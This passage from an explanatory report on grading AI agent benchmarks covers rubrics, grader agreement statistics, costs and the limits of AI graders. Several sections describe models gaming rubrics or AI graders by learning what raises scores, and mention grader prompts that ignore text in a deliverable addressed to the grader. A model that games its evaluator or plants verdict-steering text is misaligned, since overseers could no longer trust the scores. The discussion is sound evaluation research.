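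The main reason is probably that the tasks were written at different times to challenge different models. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response, and the best model at launch in January 2026 scored 24.0%. GDPx's designers wanted tasks that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would usually fail. Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents, which was meant to challenge models from the previous year, and 12.0% on GDPx. A score on either test partly reflects how hard its designers chose to make it. Scores on GDPx are already rising too, with GPT-6.2 Astra reaching 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 reaching 16.4% by late November.

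Task length is a less likely explanation than it seems. In the MIT study, tasks that took ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower, and on the Remote Labor Index the success rate didn't fall with length.

The APEX-Agents test has also changed since January. *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboard from Mercor, which runs the test, links to data for version 1.1 and gives Opus 5.5 a margin of error of 4.9 points. With 480 tasks and the original method, the margin would be at most about 4 points, so the current version probably has fewer tasks, perhaps 320 at most. Some of the rise from 24.0% to 73.5% could come from this revision.

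### Faults nobody listed and answers written to the list

Graders with a rubric tend to miss faults its authors didn't foresee, and critics add that a model can learn to satisfy the rubric without doing good work. Suppose a third agent sends Anna a twelve-page memo that covers every rule about selling a home and gives the August 2027 deadline in a footnote on page nine. The memo meets every positive criterion in the invented rubric except the one-page limit, so it scores 49 out of 50. But no senior adviser would send it, and Anna would probably never find the deadline.

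The risk grows when developers use rubrics for training as well as testing. Recent work cited in the controlled comparison of clinical models uses rubrics as training signals. Lau and colleagues packaged BankerToolBench so that developers can train agents in it, and Vidgen and colleagues suggest that the share of criteria met may be more useful for training than a pass or fail grade, because it rewards partial progress. This is sensible for training, but a model trained on one group's criteria will get better at what that group tends to list, and another test by the same group could then overstate the model's ability.

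Better rubrics address part of the criticism. A rubric's author could require the deadline in the memo's first paragraph and deduct points for advice that doesn't apply to Anna. HealthBench Professional's length adjustment has a similar purpose. None of this helps with faults nobody anticipated, such as an agent mistaking its own setup error for a discovery.

Dropping the rubric wouldn't solve the problem either. A grader who gives only an overall verdict has to remember the August deadline unaided for every memo. If one expert puts the deadline in a rubric, all the graders can be told to look for it. A rubric also lets an outsider see which requirement a deliverable failed and dispute either the criterion or the grader's verdict on it, which is harder to do with only an overall score such as 3 out of 5.

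The more convincing reply is to use both methods on the same work, as Lau and colleagues did when they had bankers rate deliverables without the rubrics. If experts refuse work that scores 98%, the rubric is missing something. After scoring each deliverable, graders could say whether they would send it as it is and, if not, which fault the rubric left out. The designer can add those faults to the next version and regrade the older deliverables against it. Until then, the number of refusals gives a rough measure of how much the rubric misses.

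## Checking how far graders agree

Suppose two tax advisers compare the same pair of memos for Anna and pick different winners. If the test's designer had hired only one of them, the AI's score on that task would have depended on which one. Designers can measure how often graders disagree by having several people grade the same work. They can then estimate how much the disagreement affects the AI's overall score. This effect is usually smaller than the effect on a single task's score.

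### What 71% agreement means

GDPval gives an AI deliverable 1 point if a grader prefers it to the human's, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. For two graders of the same deliverable,

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

Two graders have an agreement of 1 if they both prefer the AI's memo, 0.5 if one prefers it and the other calls a tie, and 0 if they prefer different memos. Patwardhan and colleagues averaged this over pairs of graders and got 70.8%.

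Two graders who chose at random would also agree some of the time. If each picked the human's work 45% of the time, picked the AI's work 45% of the time and called a tie the other 10%, they would pick opposite winners in 2 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 40.5% of pairs, where their scores differ by 1. Exactly one would call a tie in 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of pairs, where their scores differ by 0.5. The average difference would be 0.405 + 0.09 = 0.495, so chance alone would produce 1 − 0.495 = 50.5% agreement.

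Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for chance, is the share of the distance between chance and perfect agreement that the graders covered. The same correction applied to GDPval's measure gives

(0.708 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.41

The true figure may be lower, because most models in GDPval's first round lost more often than they won. If a model wins 25% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 65%, close to the result for OpenAI's o3, chance agreement rises to 58.5% and the corrected figure falls to 0.30. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models. This is partly because graders who nearly always prefer the human's work will often agree by chance.

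Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and similar statistics less applicable because their scores are ordered, with a tie ranking between a win and a loss. But Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scores, so OpenAI could have published a figure corrected for chance agreement. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes this version. By convention, an alpha above 0.667 supports tentative conclusions, and above 0.80 strong ones.

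OpenAI's data contain a second sign of disagreement. When other experts reviewed a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work.

### When high agreement means little

Graders agree by chance most often when nearly all the work gets the same verdict. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an AI deliverable was acceptable. But the best agent passed only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95.1% of the time.

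That doesn't prove the evaluators were guessing. The 2.5% comes from a majority vote among three people, and each of them may have passed more work than the majority did. If each passed 5%, chance agreement would be 90.5% and the corrected figure would be 0.41, about the same as GDPval's. We can't tell from the published numbers which corrected figure is right. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable the evaluators had passed, which protects against wrong passes but not against wrong failures.

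Their evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, choosing among three verdicts. They agreed only 56.9% of the time, but this is better evidence of shared judgment. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be about 33%, and agreement corrected for chance would be 0.36. Evaluators also chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases. A designer who expects most AI work to fail could mix in unlabelled deliverables by professionals, so that graders have enough good work to agree on.

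Agreement also depends on which systems are being graded. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that human raters agreed more when the researchers kept only the systems that differed most in quality. Agreement measured on a mix of strong and weak models may therefore overstate how much graders would agree when comparing the top two.

Readers should also check what the graders agreed about. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, experts agreed 93.9% of the time that the rubric's criteria were clear and valid. That figure doesn't measure whether they would give the same answer the same grade. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, found that for some legal tests the only published agreement is between AI graders, and for others none is published. Agreement on grades doesn't establish that the grades are valid, either. In *SummEval*, the crowdworkers agreed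 with one another but not with the experts.

### How averaging helps

Averaging several graders' verdicts cancels some of their individual errors. Suppose that 41% of the variation in one grader's verdicts comes from real differences between deliverables and the other 59% from error. With three graders, the real differences stay the same, but the error shrinks to a third of its size, about 20%. The real differences now account for 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.20), or about 0.68, of the variation in the average. The Spearman-Brown formula generalises this to k graders, where r is the reliability of one:

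reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Graders of the same deliverable | If one grader's reliability is 0.41 | If it is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Using GDPval's corrected agreement as r is an approximation. GDPval has three graders per deliverable, so the row for three applies to it.

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawings, shows how to use the formula for planning. In earlier data on human drawings, two people's creativity ratings correlated at 0.39, which gives a reliability of 0.84 for an average of eight ratings. If r is the correlation between two raters' scores, a test needs 3 × (1 − r) / r raters, rounded up, to reach a reliability of 0.75. An r of 0.41 would require five raters. A designer can estimate r from a small pilot before hiring all the raters.

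The formula assumes that graders' errors are independent. Shared errors don't cancel out, and they also make graders agree more. The formula would therefore give an especially high reliability to a panel of advisers who had all learned the residence rule from the same outdated handbook.

### Why more graders can't replace more tasks

A model's score would be uncertain even with a perfect panel of graders, because the test includes only a sample of the possible tasks. A model that does well on these 220 tasks may do worse on a different 220.

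The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give. Doubling it gives roughly the usual margin of error. For a win rate p from n independent comparisons, leaving ties aside, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With a win rate of 50% and GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points if the comparisons were independent. But the nine comparisons on each task aren't independent. If the human's memo was poor, for example, the AI has an advantage in all nine. If all nine always had the same result, the test would have only 220 separate results, and the standard error would be 3.4 points.

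The true value lies between these limits and depends on how strongly results on the same task correlate. If the correlation is c and each task has m comparisons, the squared standard error is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × c. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.3.

| Tasks | Comparisons per task | Total comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 9 | 1,980 | 2.1 points |
| 220 | 18 | 3,960 | 2.0 points |
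| 440 | 9 | 3,960 | 1.5 points |

Doubling the number of tasks reduces the standard error much more than doubling the comparisons on the same tasks, which hardly changes it. With 220 tasks, the standard error would still be 1.8 points even with unlimited graders and attempts.

Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that ignoring such groups can make the standard error much too small. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage.

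Miller also recommends comparing two models task by task instead of by their averages. Both models face the same human memos, so an unusually weak memo helps both, and subtracting one model's result from the other's removes that effect. If each model's score has a standard error of 2.1 points, one model needs a lead of about 5.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the two models' results correlate at 0.5 across tasks, comparing them task by task lowers this to about 4.1 points, though Miller's own example shows a smaller gain than his formula implies. Readers can't do this calculation unless the publisher releases results for each task. A smaller lead doesn't show that the models are equal. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) argues that many inconclusive comparisons were too small to detect a difference.

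Evidence from translation supports grading more tasks rather than collecting more ratings per task. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had three professional translators mark errors in every system's version of 181 documents, then simulated smaller studies by drawing from those ratings. For a fixed number of ratings, the system rankings were most repeatable with one rating per item and as many documents as possible. Translators often disagreed about how the systems ranked on a single document, but much less about how they ranked overall. For English to Chinese, the correlation between two translators' rankings averaged 0.29 on one document and 0.85 across all the documents they shared.

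*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches a different conclusion. In its simulations, which covered several measures of performance, a fixed budget sometimes gave more repeatable results when spent on fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each. For a plain win rate, spreading a given number of independent comparisons over more tasks can't increase the standard error. But a new task like GDPval's takes a professional hours to write and complete, while another comparison takes about an hour, so using a few graders per task can still be a sensible use of money. A designer also needs several graders on at least some tasks to measure agreement.

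Grades from the same person also form a group, because a strict adviser who grades 50 memos lowers the score on all 50. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 in one data set and from 40 to 100 in another. Riley and colleagues recommend dividing the work equally among raters and giving all the systems' versions of a document to the same rater, so that a strict rater is equally strict with every system.

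### How much experts disagree in other fields

Disagreement among GDPval's graders is not unusually high. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) had military planners check AI planning briefs against a list of requirements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' verdicts on whether AI replies met HealthBench's criteria. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had psychiatrists rate AI replies about mental health from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. In *MedTutor* (2026), two radiologists rated AI teaching material. Goldfarb and colleagues had two experts apply written standards for the quality of sources.

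| Study | Graders | Agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians | About 0.36 |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | 4 military planners | 0.42 |
| *MedTutor* | 2 radiologists | 0.05 to 0.66 |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | 2 domain experts | 0.69 and 0.83 |

The studies use different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little. The physicians' figure is a rough calculation. Each case is one criterion applied to one reply, and 77% of the physicians' verdicts were that the reply met the criterion. They agreed on 77.5% of cases, compared with the 64.6% expected if two physicians each gave that verdict at random 77% of the time.

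*HealthBench* reported agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, probably lower because its measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) used the same kind of measure and reported agreement of 0.756 between two physicians who graded a Japanese version of the test, and 0.728 between the original physicians on the cases that both versions share.

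The three psychiatrists' figures are the lowest range in the table, although they trained together for 90 minutes. Averaging their scores would raise the pooled reliability from 0.269 to 0.525, but the 0.525 comes from a calculation equivalent to the Spearman-Brown formula, so it isn't independent evidence that averaging works. Their statistic is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies, so it would also be low if the replies were all about equally good. Still, the psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention disorders, and a test designer would want the opposite.

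### Carelessness, unclear criteria and schools of thought

Two advisers could disagree about Anna's memo for several reasons. One may have skimmed it and missed the deadline in the last paragraph. They may have interpreted a criterion such as "covers the main risks" differently. Or one may believe that an adviser should answer only the question asked, while the other thinks an adviser should warn clients about everything that could go wrong. All three would lower the agreement figure in the same way, but they need different remedies.

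A designer can check for carelessness by having graders regrade some items without telling them. If a grader contradicts their own earlier verdicts as often as their colleagues' verdicts, the disagreement probably comes from inconsistency rather than a difference of principle. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, had experts score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The paper doesn't report how many proposals the experts rescored, and the percentages would fit as few as eight scores. Some experts may also have had good reasons to change their minds. Neither the HealthBench physicians nor the psychiatrists graded anything twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement was inconsistency.

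Graders can correct for carelessness through calibration, in which they score the same few deliverables separately, compare their reasons, and repeat this during the project. The designer should calculate agreement from scores recorded before each discussion. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussion can lead experts to conform to the group, which raises agreement without improving anyone's judgment.

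Unclear criteria should be rewritten. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues corrected 13 items that described mistakes, after their planners had already used the list. A "pass" on such an item meant that the brief contained the mistake, which is easy to get backwards. The radiologists agreed least (0.05) on the quality of multiple-choice questions, and *MedTutor* suggests that they needed more detailed guidelines. Goldfarb and colleagues' results show how much written standards can help graders agree, since their two experts had not helped to write the standards. But the higher figure, 0.83, was for classifying the type of source, which is simpler than judging whether a memo is good.

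Sometimes the criterion is clear but the case lacks information. Physicians split on 28.0% of HealthBench cases in which the conversation left out context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. They split on 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer. Adding the patient's age or medication to a task may therefore improve agreement more than avoiding controversial topics. It wouldn't remove most of the disagreement, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so replacing the harshest graders wouldn't help much either.

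Rewriting a rubric can also raise agreement without improving the grades. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made AI graders agree more with one another but not more with people. A designer should test a new wording on graders who didn't help write it, and check whether they still catch the faults that made experts reject work before.

Disagreement is harder to deal with when graders have different standards. Jafari and colleagues interviewed their three psychiatrists after the ratings. The first began by looking for anything that could hurt the user, the second asked whether the reply would encourage the person to seek help, and the third cared most about the user's cultural context. They disagreed most about whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. The third psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply stated outright that it came from an AI and not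 a professional, and gave 92% of replies a 2. The first was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third gave a 2 in 96% of cases, which is too regular to be carelessness. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, a score that neither psychiatrist thought was right.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that further discussion can't resolve such differences. That seems too pessimistic for this example. The designer could replace the broad quality with two criteria, one for stating that the user is talking to an AI and one for suggesting professional help. Both psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a reply met each criterion. They would still disagree about how much each one matters, but they would express that disagreement in the weights, which readers can see and change.

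If the experts still hold different views after such a rewrite, the designer should report the split. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to describe their approach before they start grading, so that the results can be labeled by approach. A publisher could then give each model one score per approach alongside the average. If the same model comes first under every approach, a clinic choosing between models can ignore the split. Otherwise, the clinic has to decide which approach suits its patients.

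## What expert grading costs and when an AI grader can stand in

GDPval's experts made nine comparisons per task for each model. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a grading took 109 minutes on average and cost $86. The bill for testing one model is therefore roughly:

- 3 attempts × 3 graders × 220 tasks = 1,980 gradings
- 1,980 × 109 minutes = about 3,600 hours
- 1,980 × $86 = about $170,000

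Nine gradings of one task cost $774, more than twice the $361 that the researchers estimate for having a professional do the task.

The true cost may be lower. The 109 minutes covers only an expert's first grading of each task, and someone who already knows the request and its reference files should be faster the next time. An expert can also rank several deliverables in one session. If judging three models' work in one session took twice as long as judging one model's, the cost per model would fall by a third, to about $114,000.

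The cost may also be higher, because the $86 figure is based on the median wage in each occupation, which works out to about $47 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people this experienced probably cost more. At $100 an hour, the same work would cost $360,000. None of these figures includes recruiting and training the graders, or the one-time cost of the human deliverables, about $80,000 for 220 tasks.

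Most of the spending adds little precision. The table assumes a 50% win rate and, as before, a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same task.

| Gradings per task | Hours | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | $19,000 | 3.4 points |
| 3 (one grader for each attempt) | 1,200 | $57,000 | 2.5 points |
| 9 | 3,600 | $170,000 | 2.1 points |

Expert grading is much cheaper when the work is short. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) paid ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists $75 each to compare 25 pairs of AI answers, or $3 per comparison, including brief explanations. These experts read short texts, while GDPval's graders had to work through spreadsheets, slides and drawings.

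### Building an AI grader

A test designer can avoid some of this cost by having a language model do the grading. The designer writes a prompt that explains what to judge and converts the files into a form the model can read. The designer then compares the model's verdicts with experts' verdicts on work that wasn't used to write the prompt.

Small choices in an AI grader's prompt matter. Artificial Analysis tells the AI graders in its legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, to ignore any text in a deliverable that is addressed to the grader or requests a different verdict. In AA-Briefcase, its test of long business projects, the graders that check rubric criteria don't get the source files a deliverable cites, and are told to check only that each citation is present, specific and well formed. A memo to Anna that cited the wrong IRS page in the right format could therefore pass.

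An AI grader can judge work only to the extent that it can access the files. OpenAI's grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, has no internet access, runs only Python code and processes sounds other than speech poorly. Some fonts also display differently for the grader than on a client's computer. Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable for such reasons.

*InsightPro* (2026), a paper on generating research ideas, shows how to compare an AI grader with experts. Three experts scored 72 ideas from 12 fields that the developers hadn't used when writing their prompts. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves and 0.43 for a weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B. Only on soundness, the quality the experts agreed on least, did GPT-6 Astra agree with them less than they agreed with one another. GPT-6 Astra had also generated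 the ideas, and a correlation wouldn't reveal whether it scored all of them too generously.

### What an agreement figure can hide

GDPval's AI grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Correcting for chance widens the gap. If chance agreement is 50.5%, as calculated earlier, the AI grader is 31% of the way from chance to perfect agreement and the experts are 41% of the way. OpenAI also trained the grader for these 220 tasks, so it could do worse on new ones.

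The AI grader agreed with the experts least on strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own writing. That may be the cause, but low agreement alone doesn't show which way the errors went, since a grader that was too harsh on its maker's models would also disagree with the experts. A designer can find out by comparing the AI grader's win rate for its maker's models with the experts' win rate, and then doing the same for other companies' models.

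OpenAI also checked HealthBench's AI grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians who had judged whether replies met the same criteria. Raw agreement would be a poor measure because a grader that marked every criterion as met would match about 77% of the physicians' verdicts. That grader would score 50% or less on OpenAI's more balanced measure. The target for an AI grader is the physicians' agreement with one another, which was 55% to 75%.

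Whether a grader passes can depend on the statistic used. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on humanitarian emergencies, required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't specify how to measure it. All four AI graders reached 0.7 on raw agreement, but only Gemini did on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. One of the others agreed with the human labels on 79% of items but had a kappa of 0.59.

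An AI grader's agreement rate depends just as much on which human verdicts it is compared with. In 13 medical studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed, AI graders agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Agreeing with at least one expert is easy because when experts split between yes and no, either answer counts as a match. Anyone publishing an agreement rate should also say who the human graders were, since the AI grader that agreed best with experts in Narayanan's comparison hardly agreed with crowdworkers at all.

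AI graders do best on narrow, well-defined questions. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had AI graders and five experts label 135 submissions for memorisation, validity and structure. The AI graders' kappas with the experts' combined labels were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, each within the range of the experts' agreement with one another. But agreement with experts on one criterion doesn't guarantee agreement on another. Haldar and colleagues found that two AI graders agreed with experts fairly well on whether summaries were true to the article, but their agreement on fluency was negative because they gave much lower scores than the experts did.

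Another check is to add the AI to the expert panel and see whether the panel's agreement falls. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) did this with three experts who answered questions about 24 cancer papers. The method is simple, but it is easy to pass when the experts disagree a lot. Their agreement on the multiple-choice questions was low (alpha = 0.34), so adding a mediocre AI might not have lowered it noticeably.

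### GDPval without the experts

GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis' version of GDPval, in which AI graders do all the judging. Each model does the 220 public tasks once. An AI grader then receives the request and all the reference files, and compares two models' deliverables, shown in random order without the models' names. It gets documents both as text and as images, so it can judge the layout.

The first version used only Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The current one, version 2.1, sends each comparison to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. Gemini grades all tasks with audio or video.

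To turn the verdicts into ratings, Artificial Analysis uses a variant of the Bradley-Terry model called Crowd-BT, which allows for unreliable graders. In its standard form,

P(grader picks A) = q × P(A beats B) + (1 − q) × P(B beats A)

Here q is the grader's quality. If A should win 80% of the time and q is 0.9, the grader picks A in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. The model calculates the 80% from the observed 74%, which corrects for random errors. Artificial Analysis estimates q from past AI verdicts rather than expert verdicts, so the correction can't remove a preference that all three graders share.

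These were the leading models in late November 2026, each at its best-rated setting (Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*):

| Model | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1,857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,830 | ±27 |

The top three are too close to separate. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons.

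Nine of the top 15 entries are Claude models at various settings, and none is from OpenAI. An OpenAI model is also one of the graders, so this isn't evidence of self-preference, but even a modest bias would matter when scores are this close. Suppose Claude Opus 5 picked a Claude model over an equally good Meta model 60% of the time, while the other two graders split evenly. If each grader judged a third of the comparisons, the Claude model would win 53.3% of them, an advantage of about 23 points. With Claude Opus 5 as the only grader, the advantage would be about 70 points. Artificial Analysis checked a similar panel for self-preference in its legal test and reports minimal bias, but gives no figures. Publishing a separate ranking for each grader would let readers check for bias themselves.

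The top 15 also includes no human professional. Artificial Analysis now anchors the scale to an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating it fixed at 1,600. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* reports that the June 2026 version set human professionals at about 1,000. If so, GPT-5.5's rating of 1,494 on that version implies it would beat a professional in about 94% of comparisons. OpenAI reported that the same model beat or tied professionals in 84.9% of comparisons. The difference may arise because AI graders rate AI work more generously than experts do, but the two tests also ran the model under different conditions.

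In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private tests more weight in its overall Intelligence Index to prevent gaming. In October, it dropped GDPval-AA from the index but still runs it as a separate test. Now 60% of the index depends on private tasks or answers.

### When experts see it differently

The clearest case of a preference that AI graders share comes from *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR. It compared two ways of having a model analyse a collection of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One used a single prompt, and the other led the model through steps such as looking for hidden assumptions and missing topics.

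Graders based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored the structured analyses 15.6% to 32.0% higher than the single-prompt versions. Graders based on GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also favoured the structured analyses. In direct comparisons with no stated criteria, AI graders chose the structured version 96.2% of the time. Of the four experts who read the analyses blind, two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and more disciplined about facts. One preferred the structured version, and one saw no meaningful difference.

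The AI graders praised the structured version most for stating hidden assumptions. The experts who preferred the other version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. A newcomer might want them spelled out, so the AI graders may have been right about some readers. Four experts are too few to establish what experts in general prefer. But these experts didn't share the AI graders' nearly unanimous preference, and a panel of AI graders from three companies wouldn't have revealed this disagreement.

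Official examiners have also disagreed with an AI grader. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a case. The researchers had tuned their systems on five past exams, with satisfactory results. All three models did well enough on the questions, but the examining committee failed every one on the written judgment. The AI grader's assessments often differed from the committee's. The models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. The study is more useful for showing that good results in a developer's own trials didn't predict the committee's verdict.

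Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *The Alien Space of Science*, where they used GPT-5.5 to compare reports from automated research projects. They recruited 50 people with advanced degrees and a background in computing or AI, and had five of them judge each of ten pairs of reports. The AI grader agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also matched the experts' majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs.

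This doesn't make GPT-5.5 a better judge of research than the experts. Suppose each expert picks the generally preferred report 70% of the time. Two experts then agree in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, the same rate as in the study. An AI grader that always picked the generally preferred report would match a single expert 70% of the time just by being consistent. Chi and colleagues give a similar warning about their results on endorsement, where AI graders agreed with the average of two experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other.

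The sample was also small. The margin of error on the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. Coin flips would match the majority on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time. Still, the result justifies using the AI grader to rank many similar reports, as Artiles and colleagues did. It gives less reason to rely on the grader when one expert in five has found a fatal flaw that the others missed.

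### Training a model against the grader

Developers can also use an AI grader to improve a model, by training the model on the grades it gives or by having the grader choose among several drafts. Both methods select work that the grader rates highly, which only partly overlaps with good work.

Suppose half of the variation in a grader's scores comes from real quality and half from random error. If a developer generates four drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, about half of its apparent advantage over the average draft is real. With 1,000 drafts, the real gain and the part due to error are both about three times as large. Training a model on the grader's scores can do more damage, because the grader's errors aren't all random. The model can learn which features raise its scores and put them in every deliverable. Listing a memo's assumptions takes less knowledge than finding Anna's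 August 2027 deadline, so if the grader rewards both, the model would probably learn to list assumptions before it learned to find deadlines.

In the experiment described earlier, training on human approval made a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. An AI grader could be easier to exploit than people, because a developer can run it millions of times. OpenAI offers its GDPval grader to the public, and Artificial Analysis names its graders and publishes many of their prompts. Keeping the tasks private stops a model from memorising them, but the model can still learn what these graders score highly. For example, AA-Briefcase has private tasks, but the panel that judges analysis and presentation in it also compares work in GDPval-AA.

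The best protection against tailoring work to an AI grader is to have someone else judge the final result. When OpenAI improved GPT-5's instructions for GDPval, it also had a GPT-5 grader pick the best of four drafts, but human experts measured the gain. If a model's win rate rises during training from 50% to 70% when the AI grades it, but only from 50% to 53% when experts do, most of the improvement is specific to the AI grader.

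### Which decisions to hand over

An AI grader can be used without an expert when a mistake would do little harm or when experts have confirmed that it answers that kind of question well.

| Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| Are all the requested files there, and do they open? | A program or an AI grader |
| Which draft should a developer work on next? | An AI grader |
| Does the memo give the end of August 2027 as the deadline? | An AI grader that has matched experts on such criteria |
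| Which of two models does better work overall? | An AI grader, with experts regrading a random sample |
| Is the advice safe, and is anything important missing? | Experts, with an AI grader pointing out possible faults |
| Is the AI's work as good as a professional's? | Experts |

The expert sample must include work that the AI grader approved, because the grader won't flag a missing deadline if it has no information about that deadline. In the structured-reasoning study, experts would have missed most of the problem if they had seen only the cases on which AI graders disagreed. Experts may also find a fault that needs its own check. After Harvey's experts said that made-up facts often decided which of two thorough legal documents they preferred, Artificial Analysis added a separate check for such facts to the test. The check compares a deliverable with the case documents but doesn't test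 citations to statutes or case law.

Experts' verdicts on a random sample can also correct the AI grader's overall result:

corrected win rate = AI grader's rate on all the work + (experts' rate − AI grader's rate, both on the sample)

Suppose the AI grader gives a model a 62% win rate over all 1,980 comparisons. On a random sample of 200 of them, the model's win rate is 61% according to the AI grader and 54% according to the experts. Subtracting this 7-point difference from 62% gives a corrected rate of 55%. At $86 each, the 200 expert gradings cost about $17,000.

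Whether this is worth doing depends on how often the AI grader and the experts agree. If we leave ties aside and treat the comparisons as independent, the experts' 200 verdicts alone have a standard error of 3.5 points. The corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points if the AI grader and the experts agree 90% of the time, but 4.1 points if they agree only 66% of the time, as GDPval's grader and experts do. At 66% agreement, the designer would do better to ignore the AI grader. Giving its verdicts less weight would help, but would reduce the number of expert gradings needed by only about a tenth.

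A better AI grader can't fully replace experts in judging overall preferences. When two experts agree only 71% of the time, even a grader that always picked the expert consensus would match any one expert only about 82% of the time. AI graders can save more money on specific criteria that experts already agree on.

The designer should repeat the check whenever the grading model, its prompt or the way it reads files changes. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI run the same document test, GDP.pdf, with different graders and different ways of supplying the documents, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two sets of scores. The designer should also repeat the check for a new field, a new type of deliverable or a much stronger generation of models. GDPval's AI grader agreed most closely with experts when grading weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's.

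Repeating the check needn't cost much if the designer keeps a set of deliverables that experts have already graded. With 100 of them and agreement of around 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is small enough to detect a grader that has become much worse. Each round should add some newly graded work from the latest models, because a grader that caught last year's mistakes may miss the ones current models make.

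## What an expert grade shows about usefulness

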